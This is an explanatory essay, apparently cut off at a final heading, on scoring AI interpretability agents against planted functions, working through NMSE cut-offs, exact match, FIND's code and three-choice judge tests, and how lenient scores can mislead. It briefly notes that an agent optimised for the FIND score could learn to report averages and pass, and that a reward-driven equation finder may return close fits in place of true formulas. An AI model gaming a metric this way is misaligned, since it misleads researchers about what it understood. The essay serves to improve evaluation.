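# Scoring agent-generated explanations against known ground-truth mechanisms

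## What it means to score an explanation when the true function is known

Interpretability research tries to explain what trained neural networks compute. Most of this work has been manual. A researcher feeds inputs to a small piece of a network, observes the outputs, guesses at a rule and then looks for inputs that would break it. An interpretability agent is a language model that automates this process by choosing and running experiments on a system and then writing an explanation of it. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes agents working on anything from a single neuron to a whole model. In one example, an artificial neuron responds strongly to some words and weakly to others. The agent tries "tree", "happiness" and "car", sees a high response to "car", tries planes and boats next, and reports that the neuron is selective for road transport.

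An agent's explanation of a neuron that researchers built is easy to check, because they know what the neuron responds to. Nobody has that knowledge for a real network. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), the first large benchmark of this kind, gave this as one reason why evaluations of interpretability tools had stayed small and improvised. The nearest substitute is an explanation published by human experts, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found some of those incomplete or subjective.

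A planted function is a function or behaviour whose correct explanation researchers know in advance because they wrote it or trained it into a model. They hide the specification from the agent. The agent runs experiments and writes an explanation, which the researchers compare with the specification. Planted functions are less realistic, since a function that somebody wrote on purpose is usually tidier than whatever training leaves inside a large network.

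### Forms of explanation and kinds of score

A function on the whole numbers from 1 to 100 might double its input, except that it returns 0 for multiples of 20. An agent could explain this function in a sentence like that one, or in a line of code that returns 0 if x is a multiple of 20 and otherwise returns 2x. It could also fill in a form with the usual rule (doubling), the exceptions (multiples of 20), and the value returned for exceptions (0).

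Researchers can score a sentence by comparing it with a reference description, which is their own statement of the truth. Either a person or a language-model judge (a language model that decides whether, or how well, an explanation agrees with the truth) makes the comparison. If the explanation is code, the scorer can instead run the agent's program and the true one on the same inputs and compare their outputs, which gives an execution score. These inputs should preferably be held out, meaning the agent never saw them during its investigation. A filled-in form suits partial credit because the scorer can give a mark for each part the agent got right.

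These pairings are loose. A judge can run an output test on a prose description by using it to predict outputs. A judge can also read code or an equation and compare its form with the true function's without running anything.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Researchers first have to decide whether to score an explanation against the system's behaviour or its mechanism. The behaviour is which output the system gives for each input, and the mechanism is how it gets from input to output.

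Mergesort and quicksort compute the same function through different steps. Mergesort cuts a list in half, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, moves smaller items before it and larger items after it, and repeats the process on each side. On the list 5, 2, 4, 1, mergesort produces the sorted pairs 2, 5 and 1, 4 along the way, while quicksort, with 4 as its pivot, produces 2, 1 on one side and 5 on the other. Both return 1, 2, 4, 5, and they return the same result as each other on every other list of numbers too.

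Suppose the hidden program is quicksort and the agent's explanation is a working mergesort. The explanation gets full marks on any output test, however many inputs the test uses. That score is right if the explanation claims only that the program sorts lists. If it also claims that the program merges sorted halves, that claim is false, but comparing outputs can't reveal the error. Somebody would have to look at the intermediate steps, or at least count comparisons.

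Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, distinguishes programs, algorithms and functions. Many programs express one algorithm, and many algorithms compute one function. Even agreement at the function level is hard to check, because no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. A scorer can try every input if there are only a hundred, but when there are too many to try, it has to test a sample, which may miss inputs on which the programs differ.

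*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an information distance, D\*, between a neural network's true mechanism and the nearest mechanism that would make a given claim false. D\* measures the average evidence each trial supplies under the best choice of experiments. If D\* is above zero, a test with error rate α that is sure to confirm the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D\* trials on average. If D\* is zero, no number of trials is enough. He, Wu and colleagues built a four-unit network with feedback loops and a one-way chain that has identical input-output statistics at a chosen delay. For an experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay, D\* is zero. Recording a single interior unit makes it possible to tell the two apart, and about 17 trials then give odds of 20 to 1 for the looped network when it is the true one.

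That pair was constructed, but He and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce something similar. They compared GPT-2 small, an early language model, with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random training seed. All six scored between 98.9% and 99.8% on a task that involves choosing the right name to finish a sentence. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads (components that move information between words) to carry the answer, while the others needed two each.

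Researchers can plant mechanisms as well as behaviours. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns human-readable code into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. *InterpBench* (2024) trained 86 more realistic transformers whose circuits, the sets of components that carry out the task, are known by construction. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues used 84 such transformers to score agents separately on what the whole circuit does and on what each component contributes. For each component, the agent picks one of five role labels and writes a note. Two language-model judges each mark the note 0, 1 or 2, and the lower mark counts.

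The ranking depends on which part of the explanation is scored. Gemini-3.1-Pro described the overall task correctly for 83% of circuits, against 75% for Claude-Sonnet-4.6, while Claude got more role labels right, 79% to 76%. Mechanism was also harder to describe than behaviour, and Gemini's notes on individual components earned only 0.59 of the available marks. Claude did much better than Gemini on a real network, Llama-3-8B. Khan and colleagues used their own interventions to work out the reference roles for a ten-component arithmetic circuit in that model, and human raters passed eight of Claude's descriptions and one of Gemini's. Ten components of one circuit are limited evidence, but a change that large is a reason not to assume that scores on planted circuits predict performance on real networks.

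Examining a network's internals doesn't guarantee a single right answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate circuits and test two candidate algorithms. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour without error, a single circuit could be validly interpreted in several ways, and both algorithms matched the network's internal states perfectly under intervention. A researcher who planted one mechanism knows which one it was, but an agent could still lose marks for a different explanation that its evidence supports equally well.

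An explanation's score also depends on how finely the true mechanism is described. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. It found that some used an algorithm called the Clock and others used a qualitatively different one called the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that both carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, despite their low-level differences. An agent that reported a Clock in a Pizza network would be wrong on the first account and more or less right on the second.

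Computer science has no settled rule for deciding when two algorithms are the same. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) discusses whether quicksort becomes a different algorithm when the pivot changes, and expresses doubt that competent experts would always agree on such cases. Yanofsky calls the decision subjective. A mechanism score therefore needs a stated level of detail, or it will partly measure whether the agent happened to choose the same level as the person who wrote the reference description.

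### Three wrong answers to one function

Scoring behaviour alone avoids these troubles, and it has one of its own: reasonable output scores can disagree about which explanation is best. The doubling function is enough to show it. On the integers from 1 to 100, the truth is f(x) = 2x, except that multiples of 20 return 0. That makes 95 ordinary inputs and five exceptions (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100). Three agents hand in three answers:

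- Answer A: 2x everywhere.
- Answer B: 2x, except that multiples of 5 return 0.
- Answer C: 2x + 1, except that multiples of 20 return 0.

Exact match counts a prediction as right only when it is identical to the true output. A is wrong only on the five exceptions, so it scores 95%. B returns 0 on all 20 multiples of 5, and 15 of those zeros are wrong, so it scores 85%. C is right on the exceptions but off by one on every other input, so it scores 5%.

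Next, we can give ordinary inputs and exceptions equal weight by averaging the accuracy on each group. A gets all 95 ordinary inputs right and none of the five exceptions, so it scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50%. B gets 80 of the 95 ordinary inputs right, or 84.2%, and all five exceptions, so it scores (84.2 + 100)/2 = 92.1%. C gets no ordinary inputs right and every exception, so it also scores 50%.

The third score takes account of how far off a wrong output is. Normalized mean-squared error (NMSE), in the form that Schwettmann and colleagues use, divides the average squared error of the agent's function g by the average squared value of the true function f:

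$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{E[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{E[f(x)^2]}$$

A lower score is better. Both averages run over the same 100 inputs, so their ratio equals the ratio of the sums. The squares of the integers from 1 to 100 add up to 338,350. f is 0 at the five multiples of 20, so subtracting their squares, which total 22,000, leaves 316,350. At the other inputs f doubles x, which quadruples its square, so the denominator is 4 × 316,350 = 1,265,400.

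A is wrong only on the exceptions, where it is off by 2x. Its squared errors total 4 × 22,000 = 88,000, so its NMSE is 88,000/1,265,400 = 0.070. B is off by 2x on the 15 multiples of 5 that are not multiples of 20. The squares of all 20 multiples of 5 total 71,750. Subtracting the 22,000 from multiples of 20 leaves 49,750, and four times that is 199,000, for an NMSE of 0.157. C is off by 1 on 95 inputs, so its squared errors total 95 and its NMSE is 0.00008.

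| Answer | Exact match, all inputs | Ordinary inputs and exceptions weighted equally | NMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2x everywhere | **95%** | 50% | 0.070 |
| B: multiples of 5 return 0 | 85% | **92.1%** | 0.157 |
| C: 2x + 1, multiples of 20 return 0 | 5% | 50% | **0.00008** |

Each column has a different winner. A wins on exact match because exceptions are rare, so missing them makes it wrong on few inputs. If f had one exception in a thousand inputs, an agent that never noticed it would score 99.9%. Exact match is fine for somebody who only wants to predict typical outputs, but it is close to useless for somebody looking for a hidden behaviour, because that behaviour is what A missed.

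The equal weighting suits that second person. B flags every exception, and its 15 false alarms lower its score by less than eight points. NMSE suits an engineer who needs a close approximation, because C is never off by more than 1, while A is off by 200 at x = 100. But C is a strange statement of the rule, since every output of f is even and, on ordinary inputs, every output of C is odd.

One could instead require complete correctness. All three answers would then fail, which is fair because none of them is f, but the score would no longer distinguish between them. The requirement also catches only errors that show up on the test set. With ten inputs drawn at random from the hundred, A has about a 58% chance of meeting no exception and passing, and B has about an 18% chance.

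Crediting parts doesn't settle the matter either, because the score depends on how the scorer divides f. If the parts are an ordinary rule and an exception clause, each answer gets one part out of two. If the scorer further splits the exception clause into which inputs are exceptions and what they return, A gets one part out of three, while B and C get two.

### Cut-offs and chance levels

Schwettmann and colleagues count an NMSE below 0.1 as a success, so A and C would pass and B would fail, but these results depend on the denominator. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for discovering equations from data, uses a version of NMSE that divides by the sum of the outputs' squared distances from their mean. The outputs of f average 95, and their squared distances from 95 add up to 362,900. Dividing by that total gives scores of 0.242 for A, 0.548 for B and 0.0003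 for C. The order is the same because all three answers share a denominator, but A now fails the 0.1 cut-off.

The other comparison is with the chance level, the score that guessing would earn. On a question with three options, it is one in three. The chance level is less obvious when some answers are more common than others. If a function returns "yes" on 90% of inputs, an explanation equivalent to "always yes" scores 90% on exact match. *Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space* (2025) compares that guesser with one that gives random answers in the true proportions. The second guesser would score 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so a reported accuracy of 88% is above one chance level and below the other. Averaging the accuracy on each class removes the discrepancy, because both guessers then score 50%. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI models, calls this average balanced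 accuracy. The equal weighting in the table applies the same idea to ordinary inputs and exceptions.

NMSE also has a chance level, but it depends on the denominator. Dividing by the variance of the true outputs, as Shojaee and colleagues do, gives the best constant answer a score of exactly 1, whatever the function. Dividing by the average squared output can bring that score close to 0. For example, if the true function doubles the input and adds 1,000, an agent that learned nothing about the slope and always answered 1,101 would get an NMSE of about 0.003 and pass easily.

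### The same disagreement with real systems

Researchers also test equation discovery systems by generating data from a known equation and asking the system to recover it. Shojaee and colleagues ran several such systems on 111 physics equations that they had rearranged into unfamiliar forms. Among the methods using GPT-4o-mini, LaSR had the lowest average error, with a normalized mean squared error (NMSE) of 0.0011, but recovered the form of the true equation 6.3% of the time. LLM-SR had an NMSE of 0.0091 and recovered the true form 31.5% of the time. On the benchmark's materials-science problems, LaSR recovered the true form more often than LLM-SR, but LLM-SR had the lower error.

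Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2026), in *Think like a Scientist*, found the same split when they tested their own agent, KeplerAgent, on the 111 equations. Taking the best of three runs, it recovered 42.3% of them, well above LLM-SR, but its average NMSE of 0.121 was more than ten times worse than LLM-SR's. Part of that gap comes from a few very large errors that raise the mean, and KeplerAgent's median error was small. Yang and colleagues also suspect that LLM-SR, which uses numerical error as its reward, returns a close fit when the true formula is hard to find. They argue that recovering the equation should count most, since the aim is a precise and interpretable form. This argument favours their own method, but it is a good one if the product is meant to be an explanation. A user who only wants predictions has no reason to accept it.

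Judging whether an explanation recovers the equation requires a choice about which differences to ignore. In Shojaee and colleagues' benchmark, the judge, GPT-4o, compares the two equations after removing parameters and constants, and it agreed with human evaluators on 94.6% of 130 sampled problems. This is sensible for physics, where the constants often only need to be fitted to data. But a judge that applied the same instruction to the doubling function could reasonably pass answer B, whose only mistake is a 5 in place of a 20.

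## FIND: running the agent's code beside the true function

If an agent writes its explanation as code, a scorer can run the code instead of asking a judge which differences from the truth matter. FIND scores most of its functions this way. Schwettmann and colleagues released the benchmark's files in June 2023, and the strongest model they tested was the original GPT-4, so the results reflect the models of that time. The scoring rules are still useful, because anyone who scores code has to make the same choices about cut-offs and test inputs.

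FIND contains 1,000 numeric functions, 1,000 string functions and 275 word-level modules. Each is a script that the agent can run on inputs it chooses but can't open.

Most of the numeric functions (85%) are a single operation with randomly chosen constants, such as a straight line, an absolute value or a sine wave. The rest add or multiply two simpler functions. Schwettmann and colleagues made some of them harder in ways that resemble real networks. They added random noise to the outputs of 15%. They "corrupted" 15%, so that over some range of inputs the function returns values close to its own average instead of following its rule. For 15% they trained a small neural network to approximate the function, and the agent queries the network instead.

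The string functions change text. One reverses it, turning "apple" into "elppa", and another replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, giving "applf". About 70% of the string functions chain such steps. For example, shifting the last letter and then reversing turns "apple" into "flppa".

For the word-level modules, a language model called Vicuna-13B acts as the function. It might be instructed to return a country's capital or to rate how closely a word is connected with road transport. Vicuna followed the factual rules 91.2% of the time, so these functions deviate slightly from their specifications. Agents explain the modules only in prose, so the code scores cover only the numeric and string functions.

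### The code scores

The agent experiments until it chooses to stop, then writes a description and a Python program that approximates the function. For a numeric function, the scorer compares the program's outputs with the true ones for inputs from -128 to 128 and calculates the NMSE. An NMSE below 0.1 counts as a success. For a string function, the scorer runs both programs on ten test strings and checks whether each pair of outputs matches exactly.

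| Model behind the agent | Numeric functions | String functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 is well ahead in both columns. Each column covers 1,000 functions, so the sampling error on GPT-4's numeric score is only about 1.5 percentage points, too small to explain its lead. The weaker models did worse partly because they hardly experimented. Schwettmann and colleagues counted an average of 4.1 rounds of queries for GPT-4, 2.1 for GPT-3.5 and 1.4 for the Llama models, and found that Llama-2 often made up the function's outputs without running it.

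A different cut-off would probably not have changed this order, but it could easily have changed the 0.33, which is the number someone would quote for how often the agent understood a function.

### What passes at 0.1

Schwettmann and colleagues print one of GPT-4's numeric investigations in full. The hidden function was

$$f(x) = 5.2 - 4.5\tanh\left(\frac{2\pi}{5.9}(x-5.7)\right)$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from -1 to 1. Here it makes f stay at about 9.7 for low inputs, fall steeply around x = 5.7 and level off at about 0.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from -50 to 50 and saw the fall happen: the output was 8.05 at x = 5, then 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It then wrote this program:

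$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 9.7 & x \le -6 \\ 9.7 - 9\left(\frac{x+6}{6}\right)^2 & -6 < x \le 0 \\ 0.7 & x > 0 \end{cases}$$

The program puts the fall between -6 and 0, where the true function is still flat. At x = 5 the program returns 0.7, although GPT-4 had just observed 8.05. The agent also reported unexpected behaviour in that interval from -6 to 0, but nothing unusual happens there.

Integrating the two printed formulas gives the program's score. (This is a fresh calculation and not a figure from the FIND paper.) Between -6 and 0 the true output is almost exactly 9.7, so the error is 9((x+6)/6)², and its square integrates to 97.2. From 0 to 128 the squared error integrates to 423.7, nearly all of it from inputs below 7. The total is 520.9. The square of f integrates to 12,601.7 over the whole range, and

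$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{520.9}{12{,}601.7} \approx 0.041$$

That is a comfortable pass. Summing over whole numbers instead of integrating gives 0.042.

The wrong answer passes because the fall takes up a small part of a range 256 units wide, and the two functions agree nearly everywhere else. An agent could report a sudden drop from 9.7 to 0.7, place it anywhere from -10 to 21, and still pass. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. GPT-4's program captures the two levels and the fall from one to the other, but it is wrong about where the fall happens, which is the only other thing to know about this function.

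With the variance as the denominator, as in Shojaee and colleagues' benchmark, the score is 0.101, and the same program just fails.

Offsets cause a bigger problem, as they did for the function that doubles its input and adds 1,000. Schwettmann and colleagues gave each numeric function a scale and an offset, both whole numbers between -30 and 30. Suppose the true function is 30 + sin(x) and the agent misses the sine wave entirely, answering "always 30". The average squared error is about 0.5 and the average squared output about 900.5, so the NMSE is 0.0006, about seventy times better than GPT-4's score on the hyperbolic tangent.

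More generally, if the function is a sine wave of height a around an offset b, answering "always b" passes whenever |b| is more than about 2.1 times |a|. If a and b are each equally likely to be any whole number from -30 to 30, except that a can't be zero, about 22% of sine waves meet that condition. FIND's agents don't seem to have benefited much from this, since the Llama models scored almost nothing. Still, an agent trained to raise its FIND score could learn to report averages.

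The cut-off also allows sizeable errors in scale. A program that returned 1.3 times the true output at every input would have an NMSE of 0.09 and pass.

When a function is corrupted, the score can miss the corruption. For example, the absolute value of x averages 64 between -128 and 128. If it is corrupted over an interval of 20 units, the longest finite interval FIND uses, the function returns about 64 inside that interval. An agent that reports the plain absolute value is wrong only there, and its NMSE stays below 0.05 wherever the interval lies, so it always passes. Agents are also asked to name the corrupted interval, but the numeric success rate in the table uses only the NMSE. Schwettmann and colleagues mention that users of the benchmark could add a separate score for the interval.

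The errors so far all favour the agent, but they can also count against it. Suppose the function is sin(x) and the agent answers sin(1.02x), which has the right form but a frequency 2% too high. The two waves match at zero but drift apart, and are almost opposite by the ends of the range. The NMSE is about 1.6, whereas answering "always 0" would score 1. Most people would call the first answer nearly right and the second useless, but the first scores worse. With an offset of 30 added to the function and both answers, both answers pass with an NMSE below 0.001.

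A much stricter cut-off would remove the false passes. *DIGEST* (2026), which tunes language models to find equations from data, counts an equation as recovered only if its NMSE on noiseless test data is below 10⁻¹². An equation whose overall scale is off by one part in a million would fail. That works for clean textbook equations when the method can fit constants precisely. FIND could hardly use this cut-off for all its functions, because no program can predict random noise and a formula is unlikely to match a neural network's imitation of a function to six digits. An agent with the right formula and a slightly rounded constant would also fail. A cut-off somewhere between 0.1 and 10⁻¹² would suit more of FIND's functions, but no single cut-off fixes the offset problem, which comes from the denominator.

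### What ten strings can miss

Exact match on strings has no problem with offsets, but it gives no partial credit. If the function turns "apple" into "flppa" and the agent's program only reverses the word, the program returns "elppa". It has found one of the two steps and got four of the five letters right, but it scores the same as a program that returns nothing.

But ten inputs can miss a rare fault, just as they could miss the exceptions to the doubling rule. Suppose a function reverses a string and replaces every z with a q, and the agent notices only the reversal. If 5% of possible test strings contain a z, the agent's program gets full marks on ten random strings with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the fault affects 1% of inputs, ten strings miss it about 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching the fault, a scorer would need 59 random strings in the 5% case and about 300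 in the 1% case.

These figures assume random test strings. Schwettmann and colleagues call their test set representative, and ten chosen strings could do better than ten random ones, for example by including at least one that triggers each step. Using the same ten strings for every agent means that none gets an easier test. But if those strings contain no z, every agent that overlooked the replacement will pass, and running the benchmark again won't reveal the error.

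It is also unclear what a string score of 0.23 means. The paper describes an exact-match test on ten inputs and an average success rate over functions, but doesn't state how it combines the ten results for each function. If a program has to match all ten strings, GPT-4's programs matched about 230 of the 1,000 functions on every input tested. If each function contributes the fraction of strings matched, the 0.23 could include credit for many partly correct programs.

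The two rules can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent writes perfect code for 30% of functions and useless code for the rest, while another writes code that is right on 60% of inputs for every function. Averaging the fractions gives 0.30 to the first agent and 0.60 to the second. Requiring all ten matches still gives the first agent 0.30, but the second gets 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006.

Current models show a similar pattern on a related task. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to rebuild a hidden digital circuit by experimenting with its input and output pins. Claude Opus 5.5 earned a full pass in 14 of 36 trials and GPT-6 Astra in 12, but GPT-6 Astra had the higher average over all trials on both of the benchmark's scores (0.484 to 0.443 and 0.743 to 0.645). Claude therefore ranks first by full passes and second by either average, though a difference of two trials is too small to establish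 that it is better at complete reconstructions.

### Later runs of FIND

FIND's published results for agents all come from models that are now more than three years old. The main later use of its code tasks, in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024), addressed a different question. That study gave GPT models five examples of the behaviour of each of 500 string functions. The models couldn't run experiments, so they had to write the code from those examples alone, and they were scored by how many test cases it passed.

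The layout of the prompt strongly affected scores. One version of GPT-3.5 scored 15.9% when the prompt was plain text and 5.2% when the same content was in Markdown, a simple system of formatting marks. The layout also changed which of two GPT-4 versions scored higher. The June 2023 version beat the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo by 21.9% to 20.1% in plain text, but lost by 20.7% to 17.4% in Markdown.

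These scores are also surprisingly close to the 0.23 that GPT-4 scored when it could choose its own experiments. GPT-4 may have learned little more from its experiments on strings than it would have from five ready-made examples. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the samples of functions differ, and the scoring may too, so it is mainly a reason to run the two conditions side by side.

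Nobody appears to have published code scores on FIND for a model from 2025 or 2026. Models have become much better at programming since the older scores were published, so those success rates are a poor guide to what an agent can explain today.

### The case for running code

Despite all this, running code has advantages over the alternatives. A computer can run a short program on thousands of inputs in moments. For any function without random noise, the same program and the same inputs give the same score. No judge has to interpret a vague phrase, either. If an agent writes "decreases non-linearly" in prose, a reader has to decide how much credit that deserves, but in code the agent has to commit to an output for every input.

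When an agent has to write its explanation as code, a correct idea can fail because of a programming mistake. Running code also works poorly for some of what researchers want explained. A neuron that responds to road transport has no natural short program, so FIND's modules need a prose test.

Most of the faults in FIND's code scores come from settings that a researcher can change. The number of test strings could be raised from ten to 300 with almost no extra compute. The numeric score could divide by the variance, so that "always 30" would fail, and a second score could cover only the corrupted interval. Schwettmann and colleagues published the agents' full dialogues and the true functions, so researchers could rescore the original programs under these rules without running GPT-4 again.

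## FIND: testing whether a written description picks out the right example

FIND scores an agent's description with a three-choice test, which Schwettmann and colleagues call a unit test. A language-model judge reads the description and picks which of three examples matches it. One is a real input-output pair from the hidden function, and the other two are distractors taken at random from other FIND functions of the same type. If the agent wrote that the function maps countries to their capitals, the judge might have to choose between "Germany → Berlin", "Germany → Europe" and "ruby → red". The judge answers ten such questions for each function, and the score is the share it gets right, which would average one third under random guessing.

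The test covers the string functions and the word-level modules. Some of the word-level modules are "relations", which return a fact about the input, such as a country's capital. Others are "entities", which rate how closely a word is connected to a topic. For an entity, the judge sees only inputs. If the topic is Greek mythology, the judge might have to choose between Athena, skiing and GPU.

A false description can pass this test, because it only has to fit the right example better than it fits the other two.

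### Checking the judge

The judge is a fine-tuned copy of Vicuna-13B, the model that also implements the word-level modules. Schwettmann and colleagues trained it on 30,000 three-choice questions, using descriptions that GPT-4 wrote after reading each function's code. Using GPT-4 as the judge would have been expensive, and nobody could reproduce its scores once OpenAI retired the model.

They checked the judge by giving it the true descriptions. A perfect judge would then get every question right.

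| Type of function | Fine-tuned Vicuna | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 0.956 | 0.900 | 0.680 | 0.345 |
| Entities | 0.981 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.390 |
| Relations | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.888 | 0.400 |

These figures are the highest scores an agent can expect. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, a perfect description of a string function would have scored 0.68 on average.

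The fine-tuned judge's lead over GPT-4 is less impressive than it looks, because its training questions covered every string function and module it was tested on. True descriptions are also easier to judge than the vague or wrong ones agents often write.

Schwettmann and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the judge with people. They took 25 entities and 25 relations, with ten questions for each, and had three paid workers answer every question using GPT-4's descriptions. The workers scored 0.708 on entities and 0.700 on relations, compared with 0.660 and 0.715 for the judge. Across individual functions, the rank correlation between the workers' scores and the judge's was 0.90 for entities and 0.89 for relations. So the judge treats flawed descriptions much as people do, at least for these modules.

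The workers didn't see any string functions, which may require expertise or a computer to work out. The evidence for the judge on strings is therefore its score of 0.956, which it got when given true descriptions of functions from its own training set. This matters because strings are the only functions in FIND with both a code score and a prose score.

### Code and prose on the same functions

| Model behind the agent | Code, exact match | Prose, three-choice test | Prose, corrected for guessing |
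|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Both scores rank the models in the same order, so either would support the same choice between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4 can explain string functions.

Part of the difference is the free third that guessing earns. Suppose the description settles the answer on a fraction k of the questions and the judge guesses on the rest. The expected score is

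$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s - 1/3}{2/3}$$

This gives 0.73 for GPT-4, 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and roughly zero for Llama-2. The Llama agents also explained almost nothing by the code score. Replacing the perfect score of 1 with the judge's ceiling of 0.956, to allow for the judge's mistakes, would raise GPT-4 to 0.78 and GPT-3.5 to 0.52. The gap between code and prose is large either way.

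The correction is crude because it assumes that a description either settles a question or doesn't help at all. If a description always rules out one distractor and never the other, the judge has to guess between the two remaining examples. The description would score 0.5 and get a corrected score of 0.25, even though it never settled a question. A misleading description can do worse than guessing, and its corrected score would then be negative.

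Guessing also makes scores for single functions hard to interpret. Schwettmann and colleagues print an individual score in green if it is above 0.33. Four right answers out of ten are enough for that, and a judge that guessed every time would get four or more about 44% of the time. It would get seven or more only 2% of the time, so seven is a safer threshold for concluding that a description contains real information.

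### Leniency or trouble with code?

The remaining gap has two obvious explanations. A description that is only roughly right might be enough to pass the three-choice test, or GPT-4 might have understood the functions but failed to write working programs.

Leniency alone could produce the whole gap. If an agent notices only the reversal in the function that turns "apple" into "flppa", it gets no credit from exact match. But a judge that reads "reverses the word" should easily pick "flppa" over "APPLE" and "bpple".

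We can estimate how far this goes. Suppose an agent finds only the general family of each function, such as "something with a reversal", and a share r of all the functions belongs to that family. The judge rejects any distractor from another family and guesses among whatever is left. With probability (1−r)² neither distractor is from the right family and the judge is certain to be right. With probability 2r(1−r) one of them is, and the judge has an even chance. With probability r² both are, and its chance is one third. The expected score is

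$$(1-r)^2 + r(1-r) + \frac{r^2}{3} = 1 - r + \frac{r^2}{3}$$

If there were five families of equal size, r would be 0.2 and the score would be 0.81, almost exactly what GPT-4 got. An agent could get that score by learning only which of the five families each function belongs to. GPT-3.5's 0.66 corresponds to sorting the functions into two or three groups.

That calculation shows the effect leniency could have, but not whether it had that effect. Schwettmann and colleagues do blame leniency, describing the three-choice test as "more forgiving" of vague or slightly inaccurate descriptions. The functions also support this explanation because most chain a few standard operations that are easy to code. Reversing a string, for example, takes a few characters of Python. In the numeric example from the previous section, GPT-4's description and program both put the fall in the same wrong place, so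 the program correctly implemented a mistaken description. However, this is only one example, and it involves a numeric function rather than a string function.

The two scores may also combine their ten results differently. The prose score averages over questions, whereas a program may have had to match all ten test strings to count, which would be much stricter. If the descriptions led the judge to the right answer on 82% of questions for every function, the judge would get all ten right only 14% of the time.

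Leniency probably accounts for most of the gap, and an experiment on the published dialogues could measure its share. A strong programming model would write a program from the agent's prose alone and run it on the test strings. A success rate of about 70% would mean that GPT-4 had identified the functions but coded them badly, while a rate of about 25% would mean that its descriptions were not specific enough.

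### Is one third really the chance level?

The models rank differently on relations. GPT-4 scored 0.78, but GPT-3.5 scored 0.37, below the Llama models at 0.46 and 0.47. This is odd, given how little the Llama agents experimented.

An agent that learns nothing and writes the same description every time should score one third on average, because each of the three functions in a question is equally likely to be the one under test. The Llama scores are too high to be explained this way. Even if the judge always got the ten questions about a function all right or all wrong, the standard error over 75 relations would be about 5.4 percentage points, and 0.46 is more than two standard errors above one third.

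Perhaps the Llama agents did learn something from the few queries they ran. The other possibility is that the questions contain clues to the right answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a striking case of this in a different kind of test. Neuronpedia, a public site for explanations of network features, stores results in which a language model reads an explanation and decides whether the marked words in a text fit it. In most of the positive examples the feature's strongest response was on the middle word. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. (Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code.)

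FIND's relations may contain a clue of this sort. Fifty of the 75 have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for countries in South America, and two of the ten questions about each of those 50 use an exceptional input. If "undefined" rarely appeared in the distractors, the judge could have learned in training to pick it regardless of the description. A judge that did so and guessed on everything else would score 0.42, not far below Llama's 0.46. But GPT-3.5 would have benefited from the same clue and scored only 0.37, so the clue can't be the full explanation.

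Chen recommends reporting every score beside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and testing the scorer on shuffled explanations. For FIND, shuffling would mean giving the judge the description of a different function. If the score then fell to one third, the Llama agents' extra 13 points would have to come from their descriptions.

### Why a missed exception costs so little

Suppose the hidden function maps countries to capitals except in South America, and the agent reports only "maps countries to capitals". Eight of the ten questions don't involve the exception. On the other two, the right answer is something like "Peru → undefined", which contradicts the description. But if the distractors are "ruby → red" and "Nile → Africa", the judge will probably still choose Peru, since it is the only country among the options. The agent can therefore miss the exception and score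 10 out of 10, and it would still score 8 if the judge got both of those questions wrong.

Schwettmann and colleagues saw this happen. GPT-4 almost never found the exceptions, and its descriptions of relations with and without them were very similar. Yet the scores were slightly higher on the relations with exceptions. The researchers attribute this to the test's leniency, which explains why the scores didn't fall but not why they rose. The rise could be noise or another effect of the "undefined" clue.

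Their suggested remedy is to include more examples from the exceptional region, but that alone may not help much. If the judge picks "Peru → undefined" over a gemstone and a river, it will also pick "Chile → undefined" over another gemstone and another river, so adding more such questions would not make the test harder.

The distractors have to change too. If "Peru → undefined" appears beside "Peru → Lima", a judge relying on the incomplete description will wrongly choose Lima. If two of the ten questions were of this kind, an agent that missed the exception would score 0.8, and if five were, it would score 0.5. The test would also need the reverse question, "Canada → Ottawa" against "Canada → undefined", to catch an agent that reported an exception for the whole of the Americas.

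### Comparing the descriptions directly

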